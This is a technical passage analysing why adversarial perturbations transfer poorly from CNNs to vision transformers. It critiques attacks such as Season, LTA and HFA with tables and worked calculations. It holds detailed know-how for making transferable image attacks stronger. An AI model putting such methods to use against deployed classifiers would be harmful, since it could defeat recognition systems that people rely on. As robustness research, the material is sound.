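That version can explain why CNN perturbations fail on ViTs, but not why ViT perturbations do better on CNNs. Suppose an attacker moves an image a small distance $\epsilon$ along the surrogate's gradient, measuring distance by the sum of squared changes. The target's loss then rises by about

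$$\Delta J_{\text{target}} = \epsilon\,\|g_{\text{target}}\|\cos\theta,$$

where $g_{\text{target}}$ is the target's own gradient and $\theta$ is the angle between the two models' gradients. The angle stays the same when the surrogate and the target swap roles.

For example, suppose a CNN's gradient is 3 in the low band and 4 in the high band, and a ViT's is 2 in the low band and 0 in the high band. The CNN's gradient has length 5, so a perturbation of length 1 along it is 0.6 in the low band and 0.8 in the high band. This raises the ViT's loss by 1.2, which is 60% of the 2 that a direct attack on the ViT would achieve. A perturbation of length 1 along the ViT's gradient raises the CNN's loss by 3, which is also 60% of the 5 that a direct attack on the CNN would achieve.

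The frequency mismatch weakens transfer by the same factor in both directions, and the CNN's loss rises more only because its gradient is larger. For one small step of this kind, any asymmetry has to come from how sensitive each target's loss is relative to how much it must rise to change the target's prediction. Sign steps and repeated updates break the exact symmetry, so real attacks could behave differently, but a difference in preferred frequencies alone is not enough to predict which direction will work better.

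Measurements of the perturbations also give the explanation mixed support. When Shao and colleagues restricted perturbations to one frequency band at $\epsilon = 0.01$, ViT-B/16's accuracy fell from 75.7% to 55.8% with the low band and to 33.4% with the high band. Even the ViT lost more accuracy to the high band, perhaps because that band contained 36 times as many frequencies.

In the example images that Aldahdooh and colleagues analysed, ResNet-50's perturbations were concentrated at low frequencies and the ViTs' were spread across the spectrum, the opposite of the pattern that would support the explanation. But their compression test suggests that ResNet-50's perturbations depend more on high frequencies than ViT-B/16's do. They attacked each model directly with $\epsilon = 4/255$ and then compressed the adversarial images as JPEGs, which removes mainly high frequencies. ResNet-50's error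 rate fell to 27.9%, while ViT-B/16's stayed at 90.2%. However, VGG-16, which is also a CNN, still had an error rate of 73.8%, closer to ViT-B/16's than to ResNet-50's.

Square Attack makes square-shaped changes regardless of the surrogate model, so the surrogate's gradient doesn't directly influence their frequencies. Aldahdooh and colleagues still found an asymmetry with this attack. They suggest that it mostly disturbs local features, which matter less to ViTs. If so, the asymmetry would come from the target model's sensitivity.

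### ViTs as harder targets

If it takes a larger perturbation to fool ViTs, then the same $\epsilon$ will fool them less often, even if their gradients point in much the same direction as a CNN's. Shao and colleagues tested this by attacking each model directly with PGD. At $\epsilon = 0.001$, about a quarter of one brightness level, ViT-B/16 was still 48.9% accurate and a ResNet-50 variant was 28.2% accurate, although the two had similar accuracy on clean images. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, no model was more than 4% accurate.

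Direct attacks with a tiny $\epsilon$ are relevant because a transferred perturbation only partly follows the target's gradient, so a perturbation of 16/255 from another model may do no more damage than a much smaller one computed on the target. Models that all fail completely against a direct attack of 16/255 can still differ widely against a transferred one.

However, ViTs are not always harder to fool than CNNs. In Aldahdooh and colleagues' PGD experiment with $\epsilon = 1/255$, the ResNets were harder to fool than ViT-B/16 and about as hard as ViT-L/16. Their ResNet-50 had 79.0% accuracy on clean images, compared with 74.5% for the ResNet-50 in Mahmood and colleagues' experiment. The two networks were probably trained differently, so sensitivity may depend on more than architecture.

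BiT-152x4 is a clearer example of a hard target. It is a CNN, deeper than ResNet-50 and four times as wide, and each surrogate in Mahmood and colleagues' table fools it on 24% to 28% of images. Perturbations made on ResNet-50 fool it about as rarely as they fool ViT-B/16. Under a direct FGSM attack, its accuracy is 60.9%, compared with 11.8% for ResNet-50.

Perturbations made on ViT-L/16 fool ViT-B/16 on 90.9% of images, so ViT-B/16 does not resist all surrogates equally. General resistance to attack can therefore explain only part of the gap. The rest must depend on how closely the surrogate and target match in architecture, training or both.

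### Larger pre-training sets

Many ViTs are pre-trained on a large collection of images before their final training on ImageNet, while standard ResNets are trained on ImageNet alone. BiT models are ResNets with large-scale pre-training, so they help separate the effect of pre-training from that of architecture. BiT-50 has the same basic layout as ResNet-50.

ResNet-50's perturbations fool ResNet-152 on 86.7% of images, BiT-50 on 55.3% and ViT-B/16 on 23.8%. Half of the 63-point gap between ResNet-152 and ViT-B/16 therefore already appears between ResNet-152 and BiT-50, which are both CNNs. BiT-50's perturbations fool ResNet-50 on only 24.7% of images, while ViT-B/16's fool it on 44.0%, even though BiT-50 has the same basic layout as ResNet-50.

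The CNN-ViT gap reversed on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 when Mahmood and colleagues used BiT-101x3, a wide, pre-trained CNN with 101 layers, as the surrogate. Its adversarial examples fooled the pre-trained ViT-B/16 more often than they fooled ResNet-56, a conventional CNN. The rates were 20.3% and 7.8% on CIFAR-10, and 39.0% and 5.7% on CIFAR-100.

Pre-training does not seem to work by making models less sensitive to perturbations. Shao and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 pre-trained on 940 million images and a ResNeXt, a related CNN, pre-trained on 100 million. Against PGD with $\epsilon = 0.001$, these models had accuracies of 24.7% and 23.0%, lower than the 28.2% of the ResNet-50 variant without such pre-training. A small DeiT, a ViT trained on standard ImageNet alone, had an accuracy of 48.9%, the same as the pre-trained ViT-B/16.

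Some evidence suggests that the amount of data does matter. *Patch-Fool* (2022), a paper on attacking individual patches of a ViT, describes work by Bhojanapalli and colleagues in which ViTs were at least as robust as ResNets if they had enough pre-training data. Under either result, shared pre-training could still lead models to learn similar features and so have more similar gradient directions. That could improve transfer between BiT and a ViT without making either model harder to attack directly.

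BiT-50 and ResNet-50 may differ in more than their pre-training, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the pre-training data. But they show that adversarial perturbations can transfer as poorly between two CNNs as between a CNN and a ViT.

### Image size and shared components

Mahmood and colleagues tested two versions of ViT-L/16, one for 224-pixel images and one for 512-pixel images. Adversarial examples made on ViT-B/16 fooled the 224-pixel version 89.1% of the time but the 512-pixel version only 39.6% of the time, even though the architecture was almost the same. Examples made on the 512-pixel version fooled ViT-B/16 only 28.0% of the time, about as often as they fooled ResNet-50.

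Changing the image size can weaken a perturbation directly. When a 512-pixel adversarial image is shrunk to 224 pixels, each new pixel covers more than two old ones in each direction, so the finest changes average out or turn into coarser patterns. Enlarging an image smooths the perturbation instead. Image size also affects how a ViT divides the image. With 16-pixel patches, a 512-pixel image has $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ patches instead of the 196 in a 224-pixel image, so each patch covers a smaller part of the object. If ViTs and CNNs are tested at different image sizes, researchers could easily mistake these effects for a difference between attention and convolution.

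Components that two models have in common may also help perturbations transfer. Mahmood and colleagues tested this indirectly with a hybrid that feeds features from a ResNet-50 into a ViT. On CIFAR-10, its perturbations transferred better to CNNs than those of a pure ViT-B/16, and worse to another pure ViT:

| Surrogate | BiT-50 (%) | ResNet-56 (%) | ViT-L/16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 43.4 | 13.9 | 88.9 |
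| Hybrid of ResNet-50 and ViT | 61.0 | 26.7 | 51.5 |

The effect did not appear in the other direction. Perturbations made on BiT-50 fooled ViT-B/16 on 10.9% of the CIFAR-10 images and the hybrid on only 4.7%, even though BiT-50 and the hybrid both contain ResNet-style convolutions. Perturbations made on ResNet-56 fooled the two targets about equally often, on 9.0% and 9.7% of the images. Convolutional components in a surrogate may help an attack transfer to CNNs, but adding them to a ViT does not necessarily make it easier to fool with CNN perturbations.

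Swin also complicates this explanation. It relies on attention within small windows, but in the 2026 benchmark, MI-FGSM perturbations generated on ResNet-50 fooled it on 28.1% of images. The rate for Visformer, which contains convolutions, was slightly lower at 26.2%.

### Changing the surrogate's weights

An attacker can close much of the gap by changing the weights of a ResNet-50 surrogate while keeping its architecture. One method, DRA, adjusts the weights before the attack so that the surrogate's gradients better match the directions in which real images become more or less typical of a class. Another, AWT, adjusts the weights during the attack so that the loss varies more smoothly around the adversarial image.

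| ResNet-50 surrogate | VGG-16 (%) | Inception v3 (%) | ViT (%) | Swin (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard weights | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 |
| AWT | 91.5 | 86.5 | 60.0 | 81.3 |
| DRA | 96.8 | 95.0 | 75.3 | 86.4 |

Success on the ViT rises from 14.5% to 75.3% with DRA, although the surrogate is still a ResNet-50. The gap between VGG-16 and the ViT shrinks from 43 points to 22. The gap between Inception v3 and the ViT hardly changes with DRA, from 23 points to 20, and grows to 27 with AWT. These methods improve transfer in general, but whether they narrow the gap depends partly on which CNN is compared with the ViT.

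Adversarial training of the surrogate also shrank the gap between Inception v3 and ViT-B/16, from 17 points to 4 in Jiang and Chen's experiments. This fits a frequency explanation, since adversarially trained CNNs have lower-frequency gradients. It also fits an overfitting explanation, in which a standard surrogate's gradients contain too much detail that only the surrogate responds to. DRA and AWT may have changed the frequencies too, so the success rates alone are not enough to choose between these explanations.

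Attacks on several CNNs at once give some evidence that overfitting to a single surrogate contributes to the gap. When Wang and colleagues combined ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet v2 and Inception v3, the success rate rose from 14.5% to 32.2% on the ViT and from 28.1% to 65.3% on Swin. All four surrogates are CNNs, so combining them should preserve features that only CNNs use. The improvement therefore probably comes from removing details specific to one network. About two thirds of the perturbations still failed on the ViT, so a difference between the families may also contribute.

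### Separating architecture from training

One way to isolate the match between architectures is to measure transfer in all four directions. Let $T_{CV}$ be the average success rate from CNNs to ViTs, $T_{VC}$ the rate from ViTs to CNNs, and $T_{CC}$ and $T_{VV}$ the rates within each family. The family effect is then

$$\tfrac12\left(T_{CC}+T_{VV}-T_{CV}-T_{VC}\right).$$

If ViTs are harder targets by a fixed number of points, $T_{VV}$ and $T_{CV}$ both fall by that amount, which cancels out. If one family makes stronger surrogates, that advantage cancels in the same way. Only the benefit of using a surrogate from the target's own family remains.

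With ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 as the CNNs, and the 224-pixel versions of ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16 as the ViTs, Mahmood and colleagues' figures give

$$\tfrac12(88.1+90.0-22.7-42.2)\approx 57 \text{ points}.$$

The two models in each family also share much of their training, so this figure reflects similar training as well as similar architecture. Replacing ResNet-152 with BiT-50 lowers the family effect to 36 points, mainly because transfer between the two CNNs drops to an average of 40%. The two ViTs are still closely related, so even 36 points probably overestimates the effect of architecture alone.

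A fairer experiment would train a CNN and a transformer of similar size on the same images, with the same augmentations, number of epochs and image size. ConvNeXt and Swin would be a good pair, because ConvNeXt is a CNN that borrows many design choices from transformers. The experimenter would train each with at least two methods, use every version as both surrogate and target, and compare the effect of a shared architecture with that of a shared training method.

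Shao and colleagues directly attacked published versions of ConvNeXt-S and Swin-S, which tests only one part of this comparison, the sensitivity of the targets. The models have clean accuracies of 82.7% and 81.8%, but they were not trained the same way.

| Direct attack | ConvNeXt-S, accuracy kept (%) | Swin-S, accuracy kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, $\epsilon = 0.001$ | 42.4 | 40.0 |
| PGD, $\epsilon = 0.003$ | 8.1 | 12.4 |
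| AutoAttack, $\epsilon = 0.001$ | 15.9 | 7.9 |

AutoAttack runs several attacks and counts an image as a failure if any of them succeeds. Neither Swin-S nor ConvNeXt-S is consistently harder to fool, so this pair shows no general advantage for the transformer as a target. If perturbations from a third model, such as a ResNet-50, still fooled Swin-S much less often than ConvNeXt-S, greater resistance to direct attack would be an unlikely explanation. A poorer match between Swin-S's gradients and the third model's would be more likely. Measuring the gradients of Swin-S and ConvNeXt-S in the same frequency bands could then show whether frequency was responsible.

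## An attack that updates the two bands separately

*Season*, an August 2026 preprint by Wang, Gao and Xu, tests premise 5, that treating the two bands separately improves transfer from CNNs to ViTs. Its method wraps around existing attacks such as MI-FGSM, and the paper compares the same attacks with and without the frequency split. Wang, Gao and Xu argue that texture dominates structure in a CNN's gradient, so an ordinary perturbation does too little to the shapes that ViTs rely on.

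### Two running sums and two signs

At each step, the attack computes one gradient on the surrogate and splits it into the blurred low part, $g_t^L$, and the residual high part, $g_t^H$. With MI-FGSM as the base attack, each part gets its own momentum:

$$m^{L}_{t+1}=\mu\, m^{L}_t+\frac{g^{L}_t}{\|g^{L}_t\|_1},\qquad m^{H}_{t+1}=\mu\, m^{H}_t+\frac{g^{H}_t}{\|g^{H}_t\|_1}.$$

The separate sums let a weak but steady low-frequency direction build up over several steps without being drowned out by the high part. The attack then takes the sign of each sum. Leaving aside the mask and the projection, it moves the image by

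$$\alpha\,\big[\mathrm{sign}(m^{L}_{t+1})+\mathrm{sign}(m^{H}_{t+1})\big].$$

Suppose the low part is +1 and the high part is −3 at one pixel. MI-FGSM adds them to get −2 and moves the pixel down by $\alpha$. The split attack takes the sign of each part separately, which gives +1 and −1, so the pixel stays where it is. If the parts are +1 and +3 instead, MI-FGSM moves the pixel up by $\alpha$ and the split attack moves it up by $2\alpha$. In the split attack, the low part affects the update as much as the high part does, although it is only a third as large.

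Updating the bands separately strengthens the low band. If the gradient were white noise, the blur would leave about 8% of the energy in the low part and 76% in the high part, with the rest in the cross-term. The sign step gives both parts the same energy, though it also adds some high frequencies to the low part. But the split also changes how far each pixel moves, from always $\alpha$ to either $2\alpha$ or zero, which could affect transfer for reasons unrelated to frequency.

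### The mask, the projection and the limit

*Season* also weights the high branch towards pixels with low saliency, meaning pixels that matter little to recognising the object. In a simplified form, the weighted branch is

$$h=M\odot \mathrm{sign}(m^{H}),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel and the mask $M$ is larger where saliency is lower. The weighting has to follow the sign step to have its full effect, since multiplying a number by a positive weight does not change its sign.

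The mask is meant to move high-frequency changes into the background. Wang, Gao and Xu want this because they expect CNNs to be highly vulnerable to texture there, and because it preserves the foreground structures that ViTs depend on. The second reason is puzzling for an attack, since keeping those structures intact should help a ViT give the right answer.

Next comes an orthogonal projection. If $l$ is the direction of the low branch, the projection removes the part of $h$ that points along it:

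$$h_{\perp}=h-\frac{\langle h,l\rangle}{\langle l,l\rangle}\,l.$$

Here $\langle h,l\rangle$ is the sum of the products over all pixels. With two pixels, $l=(1,1)$ and $h=(3,1)$, the products add up to 4 and $\langle l,l\rangle$ is 2, so the projection subtracts $2l$ and leaves $(1,-1)$. Wang, Gao and Xu use this step to stop texture changes from interfering with structural ones. But it removes only one direction out of 150,528, so the two branches can still overlap at individual pixels and in individual frequency bands.

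The two branches together can push a pixel past the limit $\epsilon$, so *Season* rescales the result to fit. For a total perturbation $\delta$ that exceeds the limit, rescaling means

$$\delta\leftarrow \delta\cdot\frac{\epsilon}{\|\delta\|_\infty}.$$

Every pixel value in the perturbation shrinks by the same factor, so the pattern stays the same. Clipping would reduce only the values that exceed the limit, which would add new frequencies.

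### Gains on CNNs and on other targets

The main experiment used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and tested eight target models. Five were CNNs, including ResNet-101, DenseNet-121 and VGG-19. The other three were ViT-B/16, Swin-T and Mixer. Mixer cuts an image into patches as a ViT does, but combines them with fully connected layers instead of attention.

Wang, Gao and Xu wrapped *Season* around eight base attacks. Besides MI-FGSM, three of them change how the attack uses or collects gradients:

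- NI-FGSM looks ahead along the accumulated direction before computing the next gradient.
- PI-FGSM passes the excess to neighbouring pixels when a pixel reaches its limit.
- VT (variance tuning) corrects each gradient using gradients from nearby points.

The other four make the perturbation less dependent on the exact input. DI-FGSM randomly resizes and pads the image, TI-FGSM imitates small shifts by smoothing the gradient, SI-FGSM uses copies with scaled pixel values, and Admix blends in a little of an image from another class.

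*Season* raised the transfer success rate by an average of 6.6 percentage points across all targets and base attacks, and by 16.0 points in the best case. This is evidence that the complete method works better than the base attacks alone under the same protocol. But the average gain was about 7.0 points on the five CNNs and 6.1 points on the other three targets, so the gap between the two groups grew slightly.

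*Season* improved transfer to CNNs more than to ViTs, so it did not close the gap. A ceiling effect cannot explain this, because CNN targets start with higher success rates and so have less room to improve. Premise 5 is only that transfer to ViTs improves, and it did. But if it improved because *Season* attacked the band that ViTs rely on more, the ViTs should have gained more than the CNNs.

### What each component adds

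Wang, Gao and Xu also switched the components on and off, using MI-FGSM and a subset of 1,024 images. The last column is the ResNet-101 rate minus the ViT-B/16 rate.

| Version | ResNet-101 (%) | ViT-B/16 (%) | Mixer-B (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 89.5 | 29.9 | 39.6 | 59.6 |
| Mask without split | 89.7 | 31.0 | 40.9 | 58.7 |
| Split | 89.7 | 33.9 | 40.9 | 55.8 |
| Split and mask | 91.8 | 34.8 | 42.4 | 57.0 |
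| Split and projection | 91.4 | 36.1 | 41.6 | 55.3 |
| Split, mask and projection | 93.2 | 35.1 | 42.0 | 58.2 |

The split alone gives the preprint's best support for premise 5. It adds 4.0 points on ViT-B/16 and almost nothing on ResNet-101, as the frequency account predicts. The projection adds another 2.3 points on ViT-B/16 but also starts to help on ResNet-101. Adding the mask increases the gain on ResNet-101 and reduces the gain on ViT-B/16 by about a point. The complete attack therefore narrows the gap by only 1.5 points, less than the split alone.

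These differences amount to small numbers of images. The unrounded percentages correspond to whole numbers of images out of 833 for ViT-B/16 and 783 for ResNet-101, presumably the images that each model classified correctly before the attack. If so, the split increased the number of successes from 249 to 282 on ViT-B/16 and from 701 to 702 on ResNet-101, while adding the mask to the split and projection lowered the ViT-B/16 count from 301 to 292.

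A net change of nine images could be due to chance, depending on how many images changed outcome in either direction. If 60 did, chance would typically produce a net change of about eight, so nine would be unremarkable and 33 would be very unlikely. Splitting probably helps for this pair of models, but the mask may not do any harm. The projection's benefit on ViT-B/16 is also doubtful, because the gain is 19 images without the mask but only 2 with it.

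The complete attack looks even more like a general improvement when we count failures. The number of images that fail to fool the model drops from 82 to 53 (35%) on ResNet-101 and from 584 to 541 (7%) on ViT-B/16.

Other attacks narrow the gap by similar amounts without splitting the gradient. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, adding variance tuning to MI-FGSM on a ResNet-50 surrogate raises success on a ViT from 14.5% to 31.9% and on VGG-16 from 57.9% to 70.8%. This shrinks the gap by 4.5 points, slightly more than in any row of the table above. Variance tuning takes more computation, commonly 20 extra gradients per step, whereas splitting a gradient needs no extra ones.

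### How far each pixel moves

The ablation does not rule out a simpler explanation, that *Season* can make a larger perturbation than MI-FGSM in ten steps within the same limit of 16/255. At the usual step size of 1.6/255, a pixel under MI-FGSM needs ten steps in the same direction to reach that limit. Under *Season*, a pixel whose two signed branches always agree needs only five.

For a white-noise gradient, the low part and the residual have the same sign at about 60% of pixels, because the residual contains some of the same frequencies as the low part. Those pixels move by $2\alpha$ and the rest do not move, so the average movement is $1.21\alpha$ per step. A real gradient is smoother than noise and would give a different average.

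This effect remains after the projection. If the projection acts on the two signed branches in the white-noise example, it subtracts about 0.21 times the low branch from the high one. Pixels where the branches have the same sign then move by $1.79\alpha$, and the others move by $0.21\alpha$.

The mask-only row of the table has a single branch, so it cannot control for the extra movement. One suitable control would be MI-FGSM without a split but with the same distribution of step lengths, for example by moving the 60% of pixels with the largest gradients by $2\alpha$ and leaving the rest unchanged. Another would use a larger $\alpha$. The ablation includes neither control, so it shows that two signed branches beat one on ViT-B/16 but not that frequency is the reason.

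Step sizes can matter this much. *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (Zhang, Yao and Wang, 2024) varied the settings of seven iterative attacks on 10,000 ImageNet images, with VGG-16 as the surrogate. Several attacks with momentum improved when the step was a little larger than $\epsilon/T$, but steps that were too large made the results worse. The paper tested steps only up to 1.2 times the usual size, so its results don't show what doubling would do.

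They also tried schedules that start with large steps and then use smaller ones. The exponential schedule uses about 63% of the allowance in the first step and 23% in the second. It raised the average success rate of MI-FGSM from 55.6% to 59.9% without changing the gradient's frequencies before the sign step, but it lowered PI-FGSM's rate from 60.2% to 52.1%.

Other evidence makes the split-only result hard to explain by step length alone. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes I-FGS²M, an attack that takes larger steps where the gradient is larger, much like the first control above but without momentum. Compared with the plain iterative attack, it raises success from 36.5% to 45.6% on VGG-16 and from 7.5% to 9.5% on the ViT. VA-I-FGSM, which uses larger steps and gradients from other classes, also helps far more on VGG-16 (53.2%) than on the ViT (9.6%). If step length were the whole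 explanation, splitting should probably have helped on ResNet-101 as well, even allowing for its 90% starting point. However, no experiment has compared the two explanations directly.

### Weak baselines and a strong one

An average gain also depends on how well the base attacks were set up. Wang, Gao and Xu say they follow the evaluation protocol of *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, which found that attacks with momentum converge within about ten steps, while attacks that alter the input keep improving for longer. *Revisiting* therefore gave the input-altering attacks 50 steps and five altered copies of the image per step, whereas *Season* gives every attack ten steps.

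The two papers report similar results for plain MI-FGSM. But on DenseNet-121 and VGG-19, the success rates of TI and SI are 16 to 31 points higher in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* than those of the unwrapped versions in *Season*. A wrapper that can move pixels twice as far per step has an advantage when the base attack is still improving. Some of the 6.6-point gain may therefore come from the wrapper reaching in ten steps a success rate that the base attack would have reached with more steps or more copies.

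DI-FGSM's results are the strongest challenge to the practical value of splitting. Without *Season*, it fools ViT-B/16 on 53.4% of images in Wang, Gao and Xu's main experiment, a higher rate than six of the eight attacks reach with *Season* added. An attacker who starts with MI-FGSM and wants to fool a ViT would gain much more from DI-FGSM's random resizing than from separating the bands. However, DI-FGSM's rate depends on the setup, and it is only 36.9% on ViT-B/16 in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, where the attack runs without momentum.

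### Other surrogates

Wang, Gao and Xu repeated the comparison with five CNN surrogates, two values of $\epsilon$ and two base attacks, with the step size set to $\epsilon/T$. The gain averaged about 1.1 points over all these combinations. The table gives the average success rate over the eight targets for two of the surrogates.

| Surrogate and limit | MI-FGSM (%) | MI-FGSM with *Season* (%) | DI-FGSM (%) | DI-FGSM with *Season* (%) |
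|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 8/255 | 51.0 | 51.9 | 66.0 | 67.2 |
| ResNet-50, 16/255 | 65.8 | 68.0 | 79.6 | 80.4 |
| VGG-19, 8/255 | 41.9 | 44.9 | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| VGG-19, 16/255 | 55.7 | 59.3 | 68.4 | 69.2 |

The improvement persists with other surrogates. If it had vanished, that would have counted against premise 5. But it is much smaller than the headline figure, partly because this experiment used only two of the eight base attacks. With ResNet-50 at 16/255, the same surrogate and limit as in the main experiment, MI-FGSM gains 2.2 points and DI-FGSM gains 0.9 (the table's rounded values differ by 0.8). The average of 6.6 must therefore come largely from the other base attacks, a difference in settings, or both.

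MI-FGSM gains more than DI-FGSM in three of the four rows, possibly because DI-FGSM's random resizing already removes some surrogate-specific detail, leaving less for *Season* to correct. These averages combine CNN, transformer and Mixer targets, so they do not show whether the gap narrowed for any surrogate other than ResNet-50.

The largest gain in the table, 3.6 points for VGG-19 at 16/255, is also smaller than the 4.3 points that Zhang and colleagues gained for MI-FGSM on the similar VGG-16 by rescheduling the steps. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different targets, but it shows that a method can achieve a gain of this size without relying on a theory about texture and shape.

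### What the low branch contains

Wang, Gao and Xu's "structural" band includes much more than object shape. Their filter keeps half the amplitude of a wave that repeats every 5.3 pixels, 73% for one that repeats every 8 and 93% for one that repeats every 16. Coarse fur, the bricks of a distant wall and the stripes of a small zebra would therefore be mainly in the structural band of a photograph.

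An object that fills half the width of a 224-pixel image is about 112 pixels wide, 21 times the filter's half-weight wavelength. A filter with a standard deviation of about 8 pixels would put the boundary at 43 pixels, closer to the size of a head or a wheel. If the benefit on ViTs came from attacking global shape, it should persist or grow with a filter that wide. If the benefit disappeared, the useful distinction would be between pixel-level detail and everything coarser.

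That second possibility fits the idea that the finest part of a gradient is specific to the surrogate, so weakening that part would improve transfer to many kinds of model. TI offers a rough check, because averaging gradients over shifts of up to two pixels acts much like a blur. In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, TI's success rate exceeds ordinary PGD's by 13 points on ViT-B/16, 17 on DenseNet-121 and 23 on VGG-19. TI also averages over five copies, which helps for other reasons, but there is no sign that blurring mainly benefits attacks on ViTs.

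All five surrogates were CNNs, so *Season* leaves the ViT half of the frequency account untested. If a ViT's gradient is too weak in the high band to fool CNNs well, giving that band equal weight should improve transfer from ViTs to CNNs more than transfer from one ViT to another. If it improved both equally, the benefit would more likely come from how *Season* takes its steps. As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication with either the original CNN surrogates or a ViT.

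## Other frequency-based attacks and why their advice conflicts

*Season* gives both bands equal weight. Other attacks keep perturbations at low frequencies, strengthen high frequencies, or change frequencies at random. Each kind of attack reportedly transfers better than the methods it builds on, so at least some of the benefit probably doesn't depend on choosing the right band.

### Low-frequency perturbations

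The simplest low-frequency attack removes everything above a cutoff from the perturbation $\delta$:

$$\delta_{\text{low}}=D^{-1}\big(m\odot D(\delta)\big).$$

Here $D$ is the discrete cosine transform, and the mask $m$ is 1 below the cutoff and 0 above it. Guo and others (2018) and Sharma and others (2019) confined perturbations to low frequencies before the first ViT paper appeared, so their work could not address the CNN-ViT gap. According to *Frequency Domain Model Augmentation for Adversarial Attack* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), Guo showed that low frequencies, as well as high ones, matter to a model's predictions. Sharma showed that adversarially trained models resist high-frequency perturbations better but remain vulnerable to low-frequency ones. The low-frequency advice therefore began as a way to attack adversarially trained models.

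*Latent Transfer Attack* (LTA; Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) applies it to ViTs. LTA uses the image compressor from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The compressor's encoder turns the photograph into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent code, and its decoder turns the code back into an image. LTA changes the code instead of the pixels. Small changes to the code mostly decode into smooth changes in the image, so the perturbation is mainly low-frequency without an explicit filter.

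The attack searches for a code $z$ that minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[\mathrm{CE}(f(t(\mathrm{Dec}(z))),y)\big]+\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\max\big(0,\;|x^{*}_i-x_i|-\epsilon\big),$$

where $x^{*}=\mathrm{Dec}(z)$ is the decoded image and $n$ is its number of colour values. The first term raises the surrogate's loss, averaged over random resizings and crops $t$. The second is a penalty for colour values that move further than $\epsilon$. LTA runs for 150 steps and blurs the change to the code every ten steps.

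Shaar and colleagues tested LTA on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives average success rates against four other CNNs and four transformers (ViT-B/16, PiT, Visformer and Swin) for attacks built on a ResNet-50 surrogate. P2FA, BFA and ILPD work on the surrogate's internal features, GI-FGSM is a variant of MI-FGSM, and DiffAttack uses a diffusion model. The last column gives the typical (root-mean-square) change per colour value on a 0 to 255 scale, converted from the reported signal-to-noise ratio.

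| Attack | CNNs (%) | Transformers (%) | Typical change (levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GI-FGSM | 62.9 | 29.6 | 13.0 |
| DiffAttack | 50.0 | 41.9 | 17.4 |
| ILPD | 81.9 | 61.0 | 14.3 |
| P2FA | 94.5 | 68.1 | 11.5 |
| BFA | 91.6 | 72.8 | 11.5 |
| LTA | 90.9 | 86.5 | 19.7 |

On transformers, LTA beats the next-best attack, BFA, by 13.7 points, but it does slightly worse than BFA on CNNs. LTA's gap between the two groups is about 4 points, compared with 19 for BFA and 26 for P2FA. LTA makes the CNN surrogate's perturbation smoother, and the improvement appears on ViTs, as the frequency account predicts.

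### Whether LTA keeps to the same limit

However, the comparison is unfair because LTA's perturbations have about 2.9 times as much energy as BFA's. They also exceed the limit of 16/255 on at least some images. If no colour value changed by more than 16 levels, the signal-to-noise ratio would be at least 24.05 decibels, but LTA's is 22.26.

The penalty is too weak to enforce the limit. Shaar and colleagues set $\lambda=10$, so if every colour value exceeded the limit by 4 levels, the penalty would be only $10\times4/255\approx0.16$. Halving the probability of the correct class raises the surrogate's loss by 0.69, which outweighs that penalty. When they varied $\epsilon$ from 4/255 to 32/255, the average success rate stayed between 89.5% and 89.9%. If the limit had restricted the attack, the success rate would have changed visibly over this eightfold range.

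Some of the extra distortion comes from encoding and decoding the photograph, which contributes little to the attack. Without an attack, this process gives a ratio of 25.98 decibels, or a typical change of about 13 levels, and fools the models on only 10.2% of images. If this reconstruction error is unrelated to the attack, the rest of the perturbation has a typical change of about 15 levels, still more than BFA's 11.5.

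LTA's perturbations may also be no easier to see than those of rival attacks. In a small study, eight people judged whether images were original or modified. They judged LTA's images original 19.0% of the time, about as often as GI-FGSM's (19.2%) and more often than P2FA's (11.5%), compared with 91.5% for untouched photographs. On this evidence, a limit on each pixel restricts smooth changes more than their visibility justifies, but LTA was still allowed larger changes than its rivals.

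LTA distorts images most when VGG-16 is the surrogate, with a typical change of 29 levels, and its average success rate on the transformers is also highest there, at 97.2%. Perturbation size cannot fully explain LTA's success, because DiffAttack also changes images by more than 16 levels but fools the transformers on only 41.9% of them. A larger perturbation should also help on CNNs, but LTA's success rate there is slightly below BFA's.

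The effect of smoothing is harder to explain by frequency. Without the periodic blur, the penalty or the random resizing, LTA had an average success rate of 96.8% from ResNet-50. Adding the blur lowered this to 82.0%, and a stronger blur in the complete attack also lowered success. But smoothing made the perturbations smaller too, so these results do not show whether the size or the smoothness mattered. The averages also combine CNNs and transformers, so they do not show what happened to the gap between them. Random resizing and cropping, which do not specifically target low frequencies, added 8 points to the version with the blur and the penalty.

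*Exploiting Pre-Trained Models and Low-Frequency Preference for Cost-Effective Transfer-based Attack* (Fan, Chen and colleagues) also favours low frequencies. Researchers have extended frequency-based methods to commercial multimodal models, which process both images and text.

### Strengthening the high band

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) give the opposite advice in *Enhancing Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers through Gradient Normalization Scaling*. They compared which frequencies influenced a transformer, CaiT-S/24, and ResNet-101, and concluded that high frequencies influence ViTs more than they influence CNNs. Their conclusion contradicts the usual frequency account, but they illustrate it with only one model of each kind.

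Their high-frequency adaptation (HFA) shows the surrogate altered copies of the image:

$$x_f=D^{-1}\big(D(x+\xi)\odot R\odot m\big).$$

The noise $\xi$ has a standard deviation of $\epsilon$, and $R$ multiplies each frequency by a random number close to 1. The mask $m$ rises from 1/4 at the lowest frequencies to 1 at the highest. If a photograph has a low-frequency wave of strength 100 and a high-frequency wave of strength 4, the copy has waves of about 25 and 4, so the low-frequency wave is about six times as strong as the high-frequency one instead of 25 times. HFA averages the gradients of 20 such copies before taking the sign.

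All four surrogates in the main experiment were transformers. The attack also includes GNS, which shrinks small gradients inside the transformer. The table shows the two components separately for attacks from ViT-B/16 with $\epsilon=16/255$ and ten steps. Its values are averages of the published rates over seven other transformers, four ordinary CNNs and three adversarially trained CNNs.

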